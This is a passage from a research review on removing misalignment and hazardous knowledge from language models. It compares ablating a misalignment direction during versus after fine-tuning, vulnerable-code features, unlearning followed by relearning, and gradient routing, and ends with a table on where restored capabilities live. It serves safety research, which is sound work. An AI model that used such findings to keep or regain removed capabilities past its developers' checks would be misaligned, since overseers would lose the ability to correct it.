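They conclude that removing the direction works when misalignment is a shortcut to an unrelated task, such as writing insecure code, and can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. But the two experiments also used different interventions, a projection and a constant push. A model can offset a constant push by writing more strongly along the direction, and the extra signal remains when the push stops. Writing more strongly doesn't offset a projection, which removes the signal along the direction however strong it is. Projecting the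 direction out during training on the medical data would help show whether the data or the intervention explains the different results.

A smaller study, *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), found a similar contrast between ablation during and after training. It used models of up to 3 billion parameters that had learned to write vulnerable code. When four internal features were set to zero while a model generated text, 88% of outputs still contained vulnerable code. Setting them to zero during fine-tuning reduced that share to 0%. Enkhbayar attributes the first result to redundant circuits that compensate for the loss. But amplifying the same features also had no significant effect, so the features may never have controlled the behaviour.

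### Where a restored capability is stored

The clearest way to tell hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge is to retrain a model on text that doesn't contain the answers, as Guo and colleagues did. If the model then recovers the answers, they must have survived in its weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the form of the retraining text also matters. About 24 steps of training on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten passages restored almost all the lost information, while text that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect.

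Slow relearning is harder to interpret. It suggests that little was left to recover, but its speed does not show which weights did the learning. Some designs narrow the possibilities. Cloud and colleagues deleted the extra neurons from their story model, so whatever returned must be in the remaining weights. Shilov and colleagues' reserved weights still exist after the removal, but they may be unable to learn. If every weight into and out of a neuron is zero and it has no bias term, its gradients are also zero, and ordinary training cannot revive it. The biology knowledge would then have returned in other weights, but the relearning test did not check this.

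| Method | Evidence about location | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Editing guided by causal tracing | Tracing before the edit (Hase), probes after it (Guo) | Often hidden |
| Editing the lookup layers | Probes after the edit | Less left to recover, on one task |
| Gradient routing | Fixed by design, and the extra neurons are gone | Relearned elsewhere |
| Selective gradient masking | Gradient sizes before the removal | Relearned, probably elsewhere |
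| Unlearning, then distillation | None, only performance | Hidden in the old weights, mostly absent from a new student |
| Ablating a direction during fine-tuning | Chosen direction, with performance measured afterwards | Mostly not acquired |
| Ablating the persona direction after training | Chosen direction and layers | Half remains, by an unknown route |

None of this evidence shows where a capability relocates, which Lo and colleagues tried to find out for a relearned concept in much smaller models. Whether a capability returns through the same weights or different ones affects what a developer should monitor. If it returns through weights outside the reserved part, zeroing the reserved part again will not remove it.
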